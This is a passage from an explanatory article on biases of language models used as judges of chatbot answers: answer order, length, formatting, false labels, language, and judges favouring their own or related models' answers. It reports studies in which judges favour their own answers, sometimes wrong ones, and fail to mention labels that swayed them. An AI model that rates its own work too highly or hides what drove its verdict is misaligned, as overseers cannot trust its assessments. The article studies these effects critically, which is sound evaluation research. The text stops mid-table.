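| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 99.5% |

The last column shows how often a single run matched the most common verdict across three to five runs of each comparison. Qwen 3 8B had the highest rate of any judge, 99.5%, and was also the most biased. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox", though it is less paradoxical than the name suggests, because a fixed preference for one position makes a judge more predictable. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated Qwen the best of the 17 judges.

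Minimax M2.7's flip rate of 18% is nearly as high as Qwen's, but its flips favour the two positions almost equally. It was also less consistent across identical runs. Its figure in the last column implies that two such runs would disagree about 11% of the time, so much of its flip rate may be noise unrelated to the swap.

Norman and colleagues define the position bias score as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, so Qwen's score of 0.192 should mean that one position wins 69% of the time. But when a judge picks the same model in both orders, each position gets one win. Only flips can move the share away from 50%, by at most half the flip rate, so Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% would allow a score of at most about 0.09. The most biased judges' scores nearly equal their flip rates, so the researchers probably measured the gap between the two positions'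 shares, which is twice as large. If so, the ranking of judges is unchanged, but Qwen's favoured position wins about 60% of verdicts.

The best judges of 2026 are far steadier than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because most MT-Bench pairs come from different models and are easier to tell apart than two answers from GPT-3.5. Harder questions still raise the average flip rate, from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is not. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8% to 25%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. Small models can be much worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of 1,120 pairs when the order changed.

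### Repeating the same comparison

Yagubyan measured repeatability by running each comparison 50 times, using the 29 pairs of good answers and two small OpenAI judges described earlier. The flip rate in this study is the share of the 50 runs that differed from the most common verdict, not the effect of swapping the answers. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely by question. One judge was unanimous on 8 questions and the other on 10, and each had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions.

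Yagubyan describes the runs as identical, but the protocol randomised the order of the answers across runs, so changes in order may have caused some of the flips. The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, based on answer A winning the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A every time, so it may have been favouring its own work, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

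Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, but this estimate is too low. If a judge's verdicts on a question split 40 to 10, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs picked at random disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The question-by-question results imply that two runs would disagree on at least 18% of comparisons.

A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of 3 runs raised this to 90%, and 11 runs raised it to 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. If a judge chooses one answer 56% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will favour that answer only about 66% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 185 runs. When the split is this close, reporting it would be more informative than adding runs until one answer wins.

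Lowering the temperature to 0, which should remove randomness from word choice, reduced the flip rates from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on the same answers in the same order. The flip rate, here the chance that two runs disagree, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on comparisons where the verdict changed at least once. The cause may be tiny rounding differences that arise when a provider processes many users' requests together, though Ayyagari did not test this.

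Rankings were steadier than individual verdicts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same model ranked first of ten in every run, and the top three and top five always contained the same models. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

Yagubyan warns that unstable verdicts could reverse close rankings and estimates that a 100-question test would contain 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run. But a changed verdict isn't necessarily incorrect, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. At the instability Yagubyan measured, a win rate near 50% on 100 questions would typically vary by about three percentage points from run to run, and the choice of questions would add about four. Ayyagari likewise found that most of the uncertainty about neighbouring leaderboard places came from the limited number of prompts.

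### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Judging each pair in both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties stops a model from gaining an advantage from its answer's position, but it can't recover the judgment the judge would have made without the bias. When a judge flips on a pair with one right answer, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, one of its two verdicts is correct and the other is wrong, but the flip doesn't show which is correct.

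Balancing the order also pulls win rates towards 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer will rate every pair of chatbots as exactly equal once the order is balanced. Wang and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which Vicuna's win rate, averaged over both orders, was 42.5% with ChatGPT as the judge and 37.5% with GPT-4. ChatGPT's result was closer to parity, but it changed its verdict on 82.5% of the questions when the order was swapped. A finding of parity should therefore come with the judge's flip rate, since a judge that can't tell the answers apart can also produce that result.

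Random order, the cheaper alternative, pulls win rates towards 50% in the same way, and a single run doesn't reveal the flip rate.

Repeated trials reduce random variation but not stable bias. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the baseline's answer always came first, so any position bias in the judge affected all ten runs. Repeats also do not settle disagreements between judges. After 50 runs each, Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions. Adding questions is usually a better way to estimate a win rate than repeating them. At the level of instability Yagubyan found, running 100 questions 11 times would reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 4.1, while running 1,100 questions once would reduce it to 1.5.

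Wang and colleagues checked some of these remedies against the majority view of three people who rated all 80 Vicuna and ChatGPT pairs. With the original prompt and random order, GPT-4 matched that view on 52.7% of questions. Six runs with the explanation first raised this to 60.9%, and splitting the six runs equally between the two orders raised it to 62.5%. They write that balancing the order "effectively ensures that LLMs serve as fair evaluators", but in their own test it improved agreement with people by only about one question in 80 over random order.

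They then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with the human majority on the 16 questions where its six runs disagreed most, and agreement with the human majority rose to 73.8%. Those 16 now match by definition, so the increase means that GPT-4 had been wrong on about nine of them. Unstable verdicts are thus a useful sign of where a judge needs help, but GPT-4 also differed from the human majority on about 21 of the other 64 questions, where its verdicts were steadier.

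Example judgments in the prompt can make a judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues added three, one for each possible verdict, and GPT-4's consistency on the near-identical answers rose from 65% to 77.5%. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same, and the longer prompts cost four times as much. With GPT-3.5, the examples mostly shifted the bias from the first answer towards the second. It favoured the first answer on 16% of questions, down from 50%, and the second on 29%, up from 1%.

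Letting the judge call a tie does not reliably reduce the effect of answer order. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to their basic prompt, order changed the verdict more often in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet the share of its verdicts that changed rose from 53% to 70%. A tie option worked better when the judge assessed the summaries criterion by criterion and wrote notes on each before comparing them. Together, the notes and the tie option reduced changes by 44% to 65%, largely because the judges declined to choose. They called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether those ties were deserved.

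Developers can also train a judge to ignore order. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on examples in which the order, length or format of the answers changed but the correct verdict did not. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 76.8% of one test set, compared with 75.7% without the training stage aimed at these biases. That stage did little to bring the judge's verdicts closer to people's, though a more consistent judge may still be worth having for its own sake.

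When a judge grades each answer separately, there is no answer order to affect the grade, but the order of items in the scoring instructions can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the order of those items changed which answer ranked first on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the judge with the least position bias.

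## Length, formatting and tone

Judging every pair in both orders doesn't correct for a preference for long answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length. A judge with this preference can choose the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. Developers can also exploit this preference more easily than position bias, since they control how much their chatbots write but not where the answers appear.

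Longer answers are often better. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview, an answer that covers research, practice questions and follow-up is more useful than one that covers only research. Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers more than their content justifies, so counting how often longer answers win does not measure it.

People also tend to pick longer answers. In AlpacaEval's tests, crowd workers preferred the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. GPT-4 did so 68% of the time with AlpacaEval's prompt and 74% with one from LMSYS. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of the workers on 62.2% of pairs, while a single worker matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. But the rule's ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the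 GPT-4 judge's ranking.

### Padded and shortened answers

To isolate length bias, Zheng and colleagues made answers longer without adding information. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

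GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). GPT-4 was therefore much better at resisting crude repetition, but with so few answers, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Chatbots also usually pad their answers in less obvious ways than saying everything twice.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested newer models with two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the expected verdict was a tie. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was cut short, so the longer one should win. The bias score is the share of expanded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

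| Judge | Length bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the shortened pairs. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore rewarded both useful and useless length, while GPT-4o and Claude mostly distinguished between the two. Claude's score is a net six pairs out of 50 and may not be a bias, because a sensible reader might prefer the shorter answer to a tie if the extra text is filler.

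### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Leaderboards can't rewrite every answer to a standard length, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the results statistically. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their method fits a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from several terms added together:

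P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that underlies Bradley–Terry ratings.

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length.
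- γ is the difficulty of the question, and ψ measures how much this model's results depend on it.

The team first estimates γ for each of the 805 questions, using the results of all the models together. It then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the old scores. Finally, to get the length-controlled win rate, it sets the length term to zero, predicts the win probability for every question and averages the predictions.

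Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and its answers to two questions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term for each question is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.4 | −0.4 | |
| Question term | +0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.61 | |
| Predicted win rate | 67% | 43% | 55% |
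| Predicted win rate with the length term at zero | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, but the regression attributes its lead to length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either as concisely as possible or "with as much detail as possible". The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Claude 2.1 |
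|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise answers | 22.9% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Raw, standard answers | 50.0% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Raw, detailed answers | 64.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| Length-controlled, concise answers | 41.9% | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| Length-controlled, standard answers | 50.0% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Length-controlled, detailed answers | 51.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

Before the correction, adding one instruction could turn GPT-4 Turbo's even result against itself into a clear win. After the correction, that gain almost disappeared, and the variation relative to the average win rate fell from 25% to 10% across the models tested. The correction worked less well for the other two models in the table. The June version of GPT-4 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones, compared with 14 before. Either the correction misses part of the bias or the detailed answers really were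 better, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

Correcting for length generally moved commercial models up the leaderboard, because their answers were often shorter. Snorkel's open model, built on Mistral, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, Snorkel's model fell eight places to a win rate of 30.0%, while GPT-4 rose 20 places to 30.2%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers.

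Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Only 38 models were on both lists, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

A developer can also manipulate the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that full-length answers would do well, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

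### When length is part of quality

The correction may remove credit a model deserves. If its longer answers win because they contain more useful information, φ will capture this effect, and setting the length term to zero will remove it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through information mass, so a preference for longer answers may reflect the information they contain and is not necessarily a mistake.

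Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want a comparison at equal length. They had originally left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for longer answers, but changed this after developers began optimizing for AlpacaEval and exploited the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Controlling for length brought the results closer to human votes, which gives this explanation some support. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can also reward length, so if the judge had valued length only as much as they did, controlling for it should not have improved the match.

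The correction is therefore better suited to comparing models whose developers may be optimizing for the score than to deciding which answers are most useful. Raw and controlled win rates measure different things, and a large gap between them is a reason to read the answers.

Researchers who control how the answers are produced can avoid the regression. Zarei and colleagues set each news summary a target of 10% of the article's length. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within a tenth of the requested word count, so a program counted the words and sent each draft back until it complied. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons before this step and 57% after it, counting only those in which the judge was consistent enough to decide a winner.

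By then, the winning summaries were only about one word longer on average, compared with 13 or 14 words before. A difference that small is unlikely to sway a judge by itself. The remaining pattern may instead arise because the models that write better summaries also use slightly more of their allowance. Without human ratings, the study also can't show how much of the original 74% was bias.

### Formatting and tone

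Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to its visitors' votes, and adjusts for formatting as well as length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: each answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text in Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, rescaled so that the features are comparable. The difference between 40 and 20 tokens therefore counts as large (20/60, or 0.33), while the difference between 520 and 500 counts as almost none (20/1,020, or 0.02).

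The regression estimates a strength for each model and a coefficient for each style feature at the same time. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, which excludes the estimated effects of the style features.

| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

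Length had by far the largest effect. If the units are standard deviations, a lead of one standard deviation in length would raise an even chance of winning to about 56%. Lists seem to matter much more when the analysis doesn't control for length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B stayed 6th overall and rose from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. Style control therefore doesn't always lower the ranks of open models, although the AlpacaEval results might suggest that it does.

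LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute the gain in accuracy to style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emoji count and tone, with tone graded on five levels from very negative to very positive. They similarly warn that a positive tone may go with better answers.

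Soumik avoided this problem by presenting the same content as Markdown and as plain prose. Four judges strongly preferred Markdown, with bias scores of +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's score was +0.10. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The sample is small, but the larger gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

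Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so controlling for length alone would not have removed its bias. The preference for formatting matters in comparisons with ChatGPT because imitation models copied its layout as well as its content. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

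### What a near-zero correlation can detect

The largest recent study of judges seems to contradict these results. For 21 judges, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023 and that developers no longer need to give it priority when checking a judge under standard pairwise instructions. They caution that they used one set of instructions and one measure of length, and do not claim that the bias would be absent elsewhere.

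However, a correlation this low is surprising even for a judge with no length bias. The models in MT-Bench differ widely in both quality and length. Vicuna, for instance, was trained on much longer answers than Alpaca was, and GPT-4 nearly always preferred Vicuna's answers. If better models tend to write more, a judge that considers only quality will still pick the longer answer more than half the time.

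For example, suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and two judges each agree with them on 85.

| | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when people prefer the longer answer | 51 of 60 (85%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Agrees when people prefer the shorter answer | 34 of 40 (85%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Total agreement | 85 | 85 |
| Picks the longer answer | 57 | 69 |
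| Correlation between being longer and winning | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The unbiased judge has a correlation of 0.14, more than ten times the highest value among the 21 judges. On this simple measure, a correlation of 0.0103 would mean that the longer answer won only 50.5% of the time. Using exact lengths would change the numbers but would not normally remove the relationship. Since the 21 judges usually picked the same winner as people, their verdicts should have reflected any link between length and human preference.

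The 21 correlations are also suspiciously close together. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation due to chance is about 0.02, yet all of them lie between zero and half of that. The calculation may be responsible. The judge compared each pair in both orders. If the program swapped the answers but did not reverse the sign of the length difference, consistent verdicts would cancel out, and the correlation would be near zero however biased the judge was. Norman and colleagues' description of the method does not make clear whether this happened.

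Other studies found clear effects with some of the same judges. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.0011 in Norman and colleagues' larger study but a bias score of +0.44 in Soumik's. Zarei and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 before they controlled the length of the summaries. Their four judges included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B, which have correlations of 0.0103 and 0.0024 in Norman and colleagues' study. Different tasks could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

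A better measure would compare like with like, as in the first two rows of the table. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. This gives 0 for the unbiased judge above and 25 percentage points for the biased one. If the "right" answers come from human votes, any length bias in those votes affects the measure, so it works best on questions with a verifiable answer.

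### Labels and languages

Judges can also respond to information unrelated to the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, such as a statement that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. Six judges, released in 2024 and 2025, assessed 100 pairs of factual explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose a story when it had the favoured label than when its rival did.

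| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |

The date changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points. A date can matter for a factual question, because an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but it is less clear why it should matter for a story. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction, at most 8 points either way. With 100 pairs, effects of that size could be due to chance.

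The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. On the stories, none mentioned the date in more than 5% of cases. But on the factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned it in 46% and 57% of cases, while the other four never did. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that someone reading a judge's explanations would miss most of this bias. But their prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have shaped the choice. A judge that reasons first might mention the labels more often, or rely on them less.

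These findings support the usual practice of hiding the models' names. They also suggest a risk when an answer reveals its origin, for instance by naming the company that made the chatbot.

The language of an answer can have a similar effect. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used professional translations of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, with 11,478 questions in each of 15 languages. Seven judges, instructed to ignore the language, chose between the correct option and a wrong one. In one experiment, one option was in English and the other in another language. The researchers measured the preference for English as accuracy when the English option was correct minus accuracy when it was wrong, the same approach as the better measure of length bias.

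Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, the results depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B, an open model designed for many languages, almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, trained specifically for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the language of the question. With Aya as the judge, a chatbot could gain an advantage by answering a German question in English.

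Judges were also less accurate when both options were in a language they handled poorly. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the judges simply prefer text that seems familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can predict the text well. The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, so familiarity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding language to the regression explained more, especially for Yoruba. The perplexity figures are noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and this could make language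 look more important than it is. Whatever the cause, an average score over many languages can hide the fact that a judge is reliable in English but close to guessing in Yoruba.

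## Judges' preference for their own and related models' answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Hiding the models' names may not prevent it, because the answers keep each model's characteristic wording and layout. A high win rate alone doesn't show self-preference. For example, GPT-4 picking its own answers over Vicuna's 90% of the time would not indicate bias if people also picked them 90% of the time. To show self-preference, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as human votes, answers they can check, or the verdicts of unrelated judges.

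In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to establish whether judges prefer their own answers. Length bias alone could also produce such a gap, if GPT-4 writes long answers and prefers long answers whoever wrote them.

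### Separating bias from quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw difference in win rates can be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 500 AlpacaEval instructions, and each then judged both sets of answers. Qwen's answers had a win rate of 52.3% when Qwen judged and 50.0% when Llama did, so Qwen seemed to favour itself. But three unrelated judges together gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen had slightly underrated them. Each of these gaps is only about 11 questions, and in a separate check the three judges' combined verdict matched human choices on just 74 of 100 pairs. The example is therefore weak evidence about Qwen itself, but it shows that the apparent direction of a bias can depend on which judges are used for comparison.

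By the same measure, a model that is bad at both writing and judging can look self-preferring without any bias. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, so if they deserve only 8%, it will seem to favour itself by 42 points. This may explain why very small models look extremely biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the reference judges did.

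### Do judges recognise their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries, in pairs, with those by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify the one it had written.

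GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that the fine-tuning procedure had not distorted the result. But it could also mean that any fine-tuning moves both scores together, for instance by changing how confidently a model chooses. The researchers call their evidence initial and say it does not fully establish the cause.

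The study did not control for the true quality of the summaries. As indirect evidence of bias, the researchers note that when two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. At least one model must be wrong, but it may be a poor judge rather than a biased one. Suppose model A's summaries deserve to win 80% of the time. If A prefers them 80% of the time and model B chooses at random, picking its own 50% of the time, the total is 130% without any self-preference. Poor judgment is a realistic concern because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 reversed 58%.

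### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Answer quality is easier to measure on questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Strong models chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

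That 86% may not be self-preference either. A model that makes an algebra mistake may repeat it when checking the work, and would then approve the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the rival answer the same. They counted as self-preference only the extra support that the judge's own answer received compared with the substitute.

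| Judge and test | Support for its own worse answer | Support for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, which had looked very biased, was in effect choosing at random. GPT-4 supported other models' inferior news summaries more than its own, on the two collections of articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used. However, GPT-5 rather than people labeled the quality of these summaries.

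On average, the control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. This average counts results that turned negative as reductions of more than 100%, so it understates the self-preference that remained in some large models. On MMLU, two of the largest still favoured their own wrong answers by around 20 points, though each figure comes from only 50 to 60 wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict had reduced the bias in Chen, Wei and colleagues' experiments, but with the new control it sometimes increased the bias, especially in Qwen models.

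### Judges of 2026

Newer models still favour themselves in at least some settings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

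All eight models ranked themselves higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Each place means beating one more of the seven rivals, so this bias adds about 17 percentage points to a model's win rate. Poor judging cannot explain it, because a judge that ranked at random would overrate its own answers if they were weak and underrate them if they were strong. But no doctors rated the answers, so the study does not show that the other models' rankings were right. Earlier models varied more. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself.

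Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times, and then graded all the selections on a seven-point scale. Two judges gave nearly everything the same scores. For the other eight, self-preference was only 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

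The two results are compatible if judges favour their own way of writing more than their own choices of content, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Labels affected scores even when there was no writing to recognise. When Chae and colleagues described a selection as the judge's own, it scored about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. But in the medical study, showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference. A judge may be less likely to connect a product name with itself than the words "your own selection", which could explain the difference.

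### Judges and models from the same family

A judge may also favour other models from its own company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models on 194 prompts, with no judge assessing its own answers. It measured support for a family as the share of comparisons that family won, counting half a win when the verdicts conflicted between the two answer orders.

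To test whether judges favor their own model family, the researchers compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly measure which family writes the best answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family bias, in points | Result of the obvious test, in points |
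|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased, but the obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to the analysis did not reduce the estimated bias. The judges were not very good, though. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55% of their verdicts, so the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

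Familiarity seems to explain much of the bias. On average, a judge gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability it gave each token of another family's answer. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%. A judge could therefore favour a related model's answer without recognising its source. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, even after controlling for accuracy.

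### Models trained on the judge's answers

Imitation models copy the style of the system they learn from, so a judge might favour models that imitate it, as it favours its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with three teacher models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two base models on each set of answers, so student models with the same base differed only in their teacher. They compared the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges.

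The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate, when its own teacher is the judge, exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher. If the calculation for Gemini's student also gives a fifth, the score is 20%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
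|---|---|---|
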